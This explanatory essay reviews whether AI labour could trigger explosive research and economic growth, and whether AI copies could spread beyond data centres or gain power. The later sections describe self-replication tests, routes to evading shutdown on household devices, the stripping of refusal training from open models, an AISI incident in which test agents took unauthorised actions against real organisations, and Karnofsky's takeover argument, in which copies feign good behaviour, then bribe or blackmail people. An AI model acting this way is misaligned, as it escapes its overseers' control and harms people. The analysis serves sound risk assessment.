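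Burtsev also finds that a group of companies can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. For example, if two companies each have a number of 0.6, and each gains as much from the other's improvements as from its own, their combined number is 1.2.

### Work that no number of copies can do

The standard model treats a good researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could together outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, at AI research. He instead divides research into tasks and assumes that AI can do some of them but not others, no matter how many copies try. This assumption fits the earlier results on repeated attempts.

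If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the others, even unlimited AI labour can raise research capacity only to this multiple of what the human staff could achieve alone:

(1 − α)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. With Tadepalli's middle value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%. The limit rises when a model can do more kinds of work, and more efficient software makes it possible to run the copies needed to approach it. An explosion requires both the range of work AI can do and software efficiency to improve fast enough.

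Tadepalli's estimates, published on 27 October 2026, are the most recent. He measures the range of tasks AI can do by the length of the software tasks models can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do them. He estimates that the returns to research effort are 3.45 for this range (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), so it probably grows fast enough, but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations.

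He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations show how often the conditions hold when the inputs vary over the range of published estimates, and those estimates differ by as much as a factor of ten on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also assumes that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold back research, so its results can't be used to settle the objection about chips.

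A similar bottleneck can arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training requires two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI researchers make one process 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, the computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. They expect such spurts because AI will probably help most with improvements that are easy to test.

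### Results from the laboratories

AI systems already do a large share of the work at AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The company also sorted its research and development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each one. The weighted share of work that Claude leads, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

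The pace of progress has not risen to match. Anthropic has run about 30,000 agents at once on a single internal platform, yet in September 2026 it found no sustained doubling of pace. If a company with 3,000 human researchers added 30,000 equally good ones, its research labour would increase elevenfold, and its pace would more than triple even with λ at 0.5. Either the agents are far from as good as human researchers across the whole job, or something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, is limiting them.

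Tadepalli's formula makes the first explanation plausible. If AI could do exactly 26% of the tasks, output would be limited to about 2.2 times that of the human staff, however many agents there were. The comparison is rough, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

Outside tests suggest that the agents are weakest at judging what makes good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and other tests have gone better. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than for the main programme. They also report that AI systems are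 sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly fourfold increase the threshold requires.

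They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but they also find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold may be close. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, though. Anthropic hasn't found a sustained doubling, but that doesn't rule out a nearby threshold, because on Burtsev's analysis a process that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress for some time.

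AI companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power any laboratory uses to run AI systems that do research. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how many automated researchers a company has, or how much adding more speeds up its research.

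## When does more AI labour change the economy rather than enlarge it?

AI research happens mostly on computers, which makes it easier to automate than most work. The wider economy also depends on work that is harder to automate, such as nursing, building and lorry driving. Adding AI workers might raise the economy's output once and leave it growing at its old pace, or it might make the economy grow many times faster, which economists call explosive growth. Which happens depends on how many AI workers there are and how much of the work still needs a person.

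### The case for explosive growth

Epoch AI argues that the economy could grow far faster than it does now if AI systems can do everything that human workers do. The supply of labour limits output, and no country can double its population in a year. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in that time, so the workforce could grow as fast as the number of chips.

In a standard textbook formula, output is proportional to labour^0.6 × capital^0.4, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Doubling both doubles output. Doubling labour alone raises output by 52%, because the new workers share the existing equipment. Even that would be extraordinary in the United States, where growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years (Charles Jones, *AI and Our Economic Future*, 2026). The extra output could pay for more chips and equipment, which would add still more AI workers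 the next year. In rich countries, higher incomes no longer increase the human workforce in this way.

The argument holds only if AI replaces people at nearly every task, including physical ones. If people still have to do some tasks, more AI workers can speed up the others, but the tasks left to people then limit the overall pace.

### Weak links

Suppose a firm designs and fits kitchens, and each kitchen takes 20 hours of design and paperwork and 20 hours of fitting. If AI makes the design and paperwork instant and the human designers learn to fit kitchens, the same staff can complete twice as many, because each kitchen takes 20 hours of their time instead of 40. Adding more AI designers after that doesn't increase output. If the human designers can't learn fitting, output may not rise until the firm hires more fitters.

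Amdahl's law therefore applies to businesses as well as computer programs. If AI can do a share *f* of the work and people have to do the rest, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times its old level, which is 10 times when *f* is 90% and 100 times when *f* is 99%. Economists call the remaining tasks weak links because they limit the output of the whole business.

Computers are the usual example of how weak links, the slow steps that hold back the rest, limit the benefits of a technology. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices (a common step in scientific calculations) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. People with a desktop computer today have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but their productivity has risen far less. Jones also warns that weak links could increase the risks from AI even while they slow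 its benefits, since an attacker who damages one link, such as the financial system, can disrupt everything that depends on it.

Automation has nevertheless accounted for around half of past economic growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti. The underlying paper, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), finds that in American industries, machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Each time a firm automates a task, it moves that task from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. But when a task becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller part of their income on it, so further improvements to it add less and less to growth.

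### Headcount and coverage

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. Call this number *H*, and suppose there are also *A* AI workers, each as productive as a person at the tasks AI can do. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and people can move freely to the tasks that AI can't do, output rises to whichever of these is smaller:

- the limit from headcount: 1 + *A* ÷ *H*
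- the limit from coverage: 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

| AI workers | Output if AI can do 10% of the work | If it can do 50% | If it can do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 1.002 times | 1.002 times | 1.002 times |
| 700 million | 1.11 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 billion | 1.11 times | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 billion | 1.11 times | 2 times | 10 times |

The figure of seven million is Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI's chips in 2025. Li and Bye's forecast for the chips shipped through 2027 corresponds to the working hours of up to 700 million people if the chips run the leading models, or up to 8 billion if they run an efficient open model. The last row is hypothetical.

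With only 7 million AI workers, the economic effect depends mainly on their number, and it hardly matters what they can do. Epoch AI likewise concludes that so few could not cause explosive growth even if they could fully replace people. Once there are billions of AI workers, the limit is the share of work they can do. Increasing their number from 8 billion to 100 billion makes no difference unless AI can do more than about 70% of the work.

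Because AI workers are cheap, they can still affect many jobs before they raise total output much. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 could be done by GPT-5 for $1 to $10. If AI could do a large share of office work at such prices, even 7 million AI workers might affect the jobs of tens of millions of people.

### A company that tried to double its output

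Programmers adopted AI early, so software companies are a good place to look for weak links. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it would double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging. It let its engineers use AI coding tools without limit.

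The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that using AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare new users only with colleagues who had not yet started gave average increases of 14% and 18%, and neither was precise enough to rule out no effect. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows as developers gain experience.

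The extra work seems to have been real. The typical pull request got larger, and developers worked only slightly more days. The share of pull requests they merged fell from 91% before to 85% at the end, but they didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes. However, these measures can miss defects that appear later, and counting changes doesn't show how useful they are.

People could not review the code as fast as AI helped write it. The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar tendency across 224 organisations, though the gap it found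 between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappeared when the analysis weighted them by contributor.

The company's spending gives a rough idea of the returns to more AI labour. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of this spending replaced spending on another AI tool that the company was phasing out, so its total use of AI grew less than twentyfold, but output probably still grew much more slowly than the AI labour used to produce it.

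### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

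| What the researchers counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers might adopt new tools just when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on GitHub Pro, a paid plan with no AI features. Activity rose only briefly after developers signed up.

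In the researchers' model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with more human effort. The number θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what arrives, and σ measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If σ is below 1 and human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply from the previous stage can raise output only to this multiple:

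(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1))

The estimates for autocomplete are about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, so the limit is 1.59 times. Each of the five stages after writing code shrinks the gain again, so an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents that work alongside the developer also help with some of the later stages, and they raised releases by 20%. Extending AI to another stage can therefore be worth more than making it faster at a stage it already does well. Demirer and colleagues caution that the model is highly stylised. In practice, developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on the other stages.

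User demand may be a further limit. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the stores studied. The share of new Apple apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention to give them.

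Both studies cover tools that still relied on people for much of the work, so they are good evidence of the effects of partial automation. They can't show what would happen once AI could also decide what to build, test it and release it.

### The novelty bottleneck

In Liang's model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of a job because of a "novelty bottleneck". Suppose a job consists of *E* decisions, and a share ν of them are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what its user wants. The user has to specify those decisions, check the agent's work, correct its mistakes and divide the job into parts. If each of these takes a constant amount of effort per decision, the total human effort is:

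*H* = (ν + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*

Here *v*, *c* and *d* are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. If ν is 10% and *v*, *c* and *d* add up to another 10%, a job of 1,000 decisions takes 200 units of human effort, and a job twice as long takes 400.

In Liang's simulations where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Liang applies the same reasoning to science. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the rest is a series of insights that people must reach one after another, AI can speed up science at most tenfold. A tenfold speedup would fit a century of progress into a decade, in line with Amodei's forecast for biology.

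The model assumes most of its conclusion, and Liang calls the calculation "essentially bookkeeping". It also doesn't rule out very fast growth. If human effort per decision halved every year, the same people could complete twice as much work every year, even though effort would still be proportional to the size of the job. Explosive growth then depends on how long the number in brackets can keep falling, and it can't fall below ν unless fewer decisions are novel.

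Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a job. For example, if the chance that an agent needs help falls to 1 in 100 by the 100th decision and 1 in 1,000 by the 1,000th, the user has to specify only about 7.5 of the first 1,000 decisions and 8.2 of the first 2,000. The model also doesn't apply when a computer can check the result and the user has no other preferences. A company that only wants a chip design to use less power needs to say so just once, however long the search takes.

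### Electricity

The Blackwell racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how much electricity AI workers need. If each of the 48,000 racks draws 150 kilowatts, including cooling, together they draw 7.2 gigawatts. Running Kimi K2.6 with very long prompts, they could write 500 million tokens a second, which works out to about 14 joules per token. An AI worker that needed as many tokens a day as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks would use about 3 to 32 kilowatt-hours a day.

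A billion such workers, each working 250 days a year, would use between 800 and 8,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The world uses about 32,000, and the largest increase in any one year has been about 1,500. At the high end, the world would need more than five years of record growth in electricity supply, with all of it going to AI. With short prompts, the same racks produce forty times as many tokens, and the total falls to between 20 and 200 terawatt-hours. Electricity could therefore seriously limit agents that work with long documents and histories, but would be a minor limit for simpler jobs. More efficient chips would lower these estimates, and larger models would raise them.

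### Robots

Software needs robots to lay bricks or lift patients, and every robot takes materials and factory time to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

If robots suddenly became much more capable, demand for them would be enormous, but manufacturers would need time to meet it. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers bought every suitable reducer, the current supply would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

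Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots the world could be making a year by the end of 2030 if demand rose sharply at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. Wartime experience suggests that there are limits to how much money and urgency can speed up production. In the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

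Billions of people do physical work. If factories made 10 million robots in 2031 and doubled their output every year, they would make a billion in about seven years. Each robot could work longer hours than a person, so fewer robots than people might be enough. Simpler machines such as drones and robotic arms could also take over some of the work.

### Could AI workers remove the limits on their own usefulness?

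AI workers could design better gearboxes, plan power stations and learn the tasks that people still have to do. The software company in He and colleagues' study is a small example. When human reviewers fell behind, the company used AI to review code, and within a few months AI was reviewing more of it than people were. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise. If companies can automate each new bottleneck this quickly, weak links will delay growth without stopping it. Epoch AI also suggests that millions of AI workers could learn on the job in parallel and share what they learn, which could help AI pick up missing skills very quickly.

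Physical bottlenecks will probably take longer to overcome. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they largely leave out robots that build other robots. They expect such robots to speed up production eventually, but only after factories have produced the first few waves.

Forecasts of economic growth differ mainly in how soon they expect this kind of automation. Jones thinks growth will speed up substantially only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper includes estimates that AI would raise output by just 4% by 2040, and that explosive growth might not be detectable until after 2100. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post replying to Jones, says the paper's fastest scenario has growth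 rising to 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. An economy doubles in under six years at 13% annual growth, and in under three at 30%.

Past automation may be a poor guide to how fast future automation will happen, because engineers had to design earlier machines for particular tasks, while a general AI system might learn many tasks at once. That makes 30% growth by 2040 hard to rule out. But growth that fast in the early 2030s would probably require either far more robot production than Denain and Rivière consider plausible, or some way for AI to make human manual workers much more productive.

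## Can a deployed system spread beyond the data centres it started in?

A trained model can start work in a new place as soon as its weights are copied to suitable computers there. The developer can do this by renting or building more data centres, and other people can do it if the developer has released the weights openly. A system could also run on computers without their owners' permission, either because a person put it there or because an agent copied itself. A copy needs the same hardware in all three cases, but different people pay for the hardware and can turn the copy off.

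### What one copy needs

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Epoch AI puts the memory of a 72-chip GB200 rack at 13.4 terabytes, or about 186 gigabytes per chip, so three chips can hold the model. Twenty-one consumer gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each can also hold it.

The copy also needs working memory for its KV cache. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6 uses about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token session, which implies about 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token session.

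| Hardware | Total memory | Left after loading the weights once | Sessions of 128,000 tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 consumer cards | 504 GB | 4 GB | None |
| Three GB200 chips | 558 GB | 58 GB | 12 |
| A rack of 72 GB200 chips | 13,400 GB | 12,900 GB | About 2,900 |

These are upper limits, because the software also needs some memory and the chips may reach their arithmetic or bandwidth limits first. Other models need much more working memory. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, estimate that with LLaMA3-70B, an older open model with less than a tenth as many weights, a single request from most kinds of agent can need more memory than a B200 chip has. They note that a coding agent's context can quickly grow to 300,000 tokens.

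The same chips can run many more copies in one building than in small groups around the world, because all the sessions on a rack can share one set of weights. If the owner moved the rack's chips to 24 separate sites with three chips each, every site would need its own set. The weights would then take up 12 of the 13.4 terabytes of memory, leaving room for only about 300 long sessions in total.

### Splitting one model between distant machines

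The 21 consumer cards can be in different buildings. A language model passes each token through a stack of similar blocks, so each machine can hold a few blocks and send its results to the next. Sun, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models*, studied Petals, a system that splits models this way over the internet. They point out that an ordinary gaming card can do the arithmetic for one step of a 176-billion-weight model in under a second, but lacks the memory to hold the model.

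A single machine can get around this by keeping the weights in slower storage and loading them as needed. For a model with 175 billion weights, this takes at least 11 seconds per token. At that speed, a 100,000-token task takes nearly 13 days, compared with about half an hour for Claude Opus 5 at its standard speed.

Splitting the model is faster, but every token has to visit every machine. In Sun and colleagues' formula, the time per token is the sum, over all the machines, of:

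travel time + (number of blocks on the machine × time per block)

Slow links between home computers make each copy of a model far slower, but they don't reduce the number of copies that fit in memory. Suppose one copy is split across 21 home computers, each with one card, and each computer adds 50 milliseconds of network delay. The delay alone is then 1.05 seconds per token, so the copy writes less than one token a second however fast the cards are. But 2,100 such cards can hold 100 sets of the weights whether they are in one building or in 2,100 homes.

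Scattered machines are also less reliable. If each home computer is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 21 are available at once only 34% of the time. Petals can recover from a failure by sending saved inputs to a replacement machine, but someone has to provide the spare hardware.

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, measured the effect of distance on a 30-billion-weight model split between three machines, each with one gaming card. Each transfer between machines took 10 milliseconds when they were in one data centre and 58 milliseconds when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication rose from 18% of the running time to 57%, and the whole process took a little less than twice as long. A larger model split between more homes would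 lose much more speed.

Operators can recover some of the lost output by giving the machines several batches of work, so that each machine can process one batch while sending another. Chen and colleagues' system, which does this and compresses the data it sends, produced up to 1.76 times as much output as earlier systems. They recommend it for work that doesn't need an immediate response, such as processing a large collection of documents. Ordinary speculative decoding, which speeds up models in data centres, reduced output over slow links because the guessed tokens also had to travel between machines.

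Chips in a data centre can also work on the same token at once, but they have to exchange results within every block. *NetKV* (2026) gives the speed of links inside one machine as 100 to 600 gigabytes a second, while the home connections Chen and colleagues describe carry at most about 0.06. That is too slow for these exchanges, so machines connected over the internet have to take turns on each token.

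Links between data centres are much better, though they can still leave expensive chips idle. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) models a system that reads prompts in one data centre and writes the answers in another, 1,000 kilometres away. With a 70-billion-weight model and 4,000-token prompts, a shared 10-gigabit link keeps the chips busy only 12% of the time, and users wait almost 10 seconds for the first token. A 400-gigabit link raises chip use to 84% and cuts the wait to 1.4 seconds. Zhao and Liu expect operators to use different kinds of chip for reading and writing, which would make fast links more important. But in the simulation, at list prices for chips, processing a prompt again was cheaper than sending its cache if nobody would reuse it.

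These problems don't arise when a distant data centre runs the whole model, because only the prompt and the answer have to travel. *WANSpec* (2026) reports more than 900,000 measurements of response times between Amazon's cloud regions. Queues in busy regions sometimes caused more delay than distance did, so a user could get a faster answer from another continent. A developer can therefore run complete copies all over the world with little loss of speed.

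### Growth that the developer pays for

A developer can send a 500-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in under seven minutes, so copying hardly slows its spread. Getting chips takes much longer, because the developer has to negotiate contracts for existing ones or wait for factories to make more. New chips also need buildings and electricity. Zhao and Liu cite an Epoch AI finding that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in two years or less.

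Expansion also has to be worth the cost. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users find acceptable, produces about 3 million tokens in a day, worth $12. At GPT-5.5's price, the same output would bring in about $90. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price after paying to run the model, which would leave $45 a day for research, staff and more chips. (These figures leave out what customers pay for input tokens.)

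If copies multiply faster than demand for their work, the price of that work falls, and investors may stop paying for data centres. Authorised growth can be very fast, but suppliers, electricity companies, customers and lenders must all keep agreeing to it.

### Models that anyone can run

Releasing a model's weights openly lets people run it on chips that the developer could never have rented, though it doesn't add to the world's supply of chips. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, close to GPT-5's score in August 2025 and 8 points below GPT-5.5, which was released in April 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, used outside data to estimate that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Any organisation that can rent a few data-centre chips can therefore run a model that would have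 been among the best in the world less than a year earlier.

Households are less able to run large models. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a single gaming card. A trillion-weight model needs 22 such cards to hold its weights and the data for one long session. Enthusiasts can buy that many, but most people who want to use a large open model will find it easier to pay a company that runs it for thousands of customers.

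Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back or fix weaknesses in their copies. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse harmful requests, and can turn off any separate monitoring software. The number of copies may keep growing for years after release, because improvements in consumer hardware make the same model cheaper to run.

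### Tests of self-replication

In 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control obtain computing power and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to these agents growing into a large population. This was an argument about future systems, so it could not show whether any existing model could replicate in this way.

AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether agents can obtain a model's weights, get money or computing power, start copies on new machines and keep them running. It has 20 families of tasks, which the agents attempt in isolated environments with simulated versions of many outside services. Of the seven models AISI first tested, the best had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in only nine families.

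Progress since then has been fast. On 11 of the 20 families, AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. But AISI judged these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the later steps of starting copies and keeping them running. AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate without instructions.

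The tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at demonstrating it. An agent probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do one of the necessary tasks, but it may be able to do every task separately and still fail to combine them. AISI doesn't claim otherwise.

Later experiments tested the whole sequence. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported what Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) calls the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and deliberately put weaknesses in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*,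 compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less success on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which achieved the 81%, was also copying a different model. It had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen, an open Chinese model. A closed model can spread copies of itself only if its weights leave the developer's control. An agent that installs an open model instead spreads only that model's abilities, which may be much weaker than its own.

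A further evaluation from Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026), studied whether models could spread between cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2 (an earlier version of the open model GLM 5.3) and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from these tests, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

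The models that could do the whole job were therefore probably too large for the devices. If GLM-5.2 is about as large as GLM-5.3, which has 744 billion weights, it needs around 372 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-replicating systems may be possible soon afterwards. Their forecast extrapolates over a short period, but it is based on simplified tests, and real devices might be harder than the tests.

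An independent review rated the earlier evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", because the only two studies it assessed on the subject pointed in opposite directions. The review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI systems hard to control, and found that none gave strong evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't settle how much newer ones can do. For the most dangerous abilities, strong evidence from outside the laboratory may never exist, since a fully realistic test of self-replication would mean releasing a system that might spread.

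### Whether an unauthorised population could keep growing

Being able to make one copy doesn't guarantee growth. A population of agents that rents its computers has to earn more than it spends to pay for new copies. Suppose, for illustration, that a GB200 chip rents for $4 an hour. Three chips would then cost $288 a day, so twelve agents sharing them would each have to earn $24 a day just to cover the rent. The population could double only after saving enough to rent a second set.

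A system trying to spread might not earn much from honest work, because large companies offer similar or better models and spread their hardware costs over many more users. Customers would have little reason to pay more for the same work from an unknown supplier. Crime might pay better, but it also gives victims, banks and the police a reason to look for the source. Identity checks are another barrier, though they may not remain one. In AISI's early tests, models failed completely at a simulated check of the kind financial companies use, but AISI expected this to change as models got better at making images.

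Using other people's computers without permission avoids the rent but limits the choice of hardware. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned that a rogue AI could copy itself to "thousands of computers around the world". A thousand gaming computers might hold a thousand copies of a small model, but they could hold at most 47 copies of a trillion-weight model, and those would run very slowly. Data-centre chips could run large models well, but they are expensive, and their owners have good reasons to notice if someone else is using them.

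Copying a large model to another machine is also easy to notice. O'Reilly argued that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would almost certainly attract attention. Kimi K2.6 is five times that size and would take 11 hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A 15-gigabyte model would take 20 minutes and be much easier to miss. The models that could do the most damage are therefore the easiest to detect, at least while they are this large.

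Unusual traffic revealed a real incident in July 2026, although the agents were not replicating. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that agents with internet access attempted 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Security staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems, investigated, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They could act quickly because AISI controlled the systems running the test, but the agents had already been active for some time, and it was too late to prevent their earlier actions.

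Nobody would have that kind of control over a model running on thousands of household devices. Each owner could disconnect their own device, but many would never know they needed to. Zhou and Freeman therefore think a population of these copies would be hard to shut down, although it might take days to double.

The outcome depends on whether copies appear faster than people remove them. If the population would double every *d* days without any removals, and people remove half of the existing copies every *h* days, then after *t* days its size is multiplied by:

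2^(*t* ÷ *d* − *t* ÷ *h*)

With a doubling time of three days and no removals, one copy becomes about a million in 60 days. If people remove half the copies every four days, there are only 32 after 60 days. If they remove half every three days, the population doesn't grow. Even without removals, growth would slow as the population ran out of vulnerable devices powerful enough to run a copy. A slow-growing population is much easier to contain if manufacturers can fix many devices at once, but it could last a long time on devices that nobody updates.

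A system that spread to 100,000 devices would not have much computing power. If each device wrote one token a second, their combined output would be a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates for one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with short prompts, and the tokens would come from a much smaller model. A developer could add the same capacity by renting part of a rack. But the system would be harder to shut down on the devices than on the rack, because 100,000 separate owners would have to find and clean their own devices, while the developer could turn the rack off.

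## Do greater numbers of AI copies confer power over people and states?

A population of AI copies that nobody can shut down may still be too weak to make anyone obey it. AI systems might gain power over people by acting together against humanity. They might also give a ruler, company or faction more power by serving it so reliably that it no longer needs the people who could refuse its orders. More copies would help in both cases, but only if they were loyal to the same side and could do the work that people do now.

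### Karnofsky's argument

Many accounts of an AI takeover rely on a system far cleverer than people, with what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than humans could also win, by numbers and coordination. His argument has four steps:

1. Whoever builds the first human-level system can run several hundred million copies of it, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces.
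2. The copies earn money and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, so their number may reach billions.
3. The copies share an aim that conflicts with humanity's, and they coordinate to pursue it.
4. They then rival humanity in skilled workers and resources, and could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

Karnofsky compares AI copies to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He assumes that AI systems would try to do this and leaves the reasons to later posts, so he argues only about whether they could win.

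Because people could switch off the servers, Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they control some property where they are safe from shutdown. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or use a company's own data centre while appearing to do their normal work. From a safe base they could develop weapons, and governments might then hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He calls these scenarios "necessarily speculative".

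### What the copies would need

The number of copies is the easiest premise to accept. Li and Bye forecast 33 to 171 million agents running on chips shipped through 2027, which is not far below Karnofsky's several hundred million. But his copies can do anything a person can do from a computer, while today's agents still fail at many kinds of remote work. The agents in the forecast would also work for many different customers.

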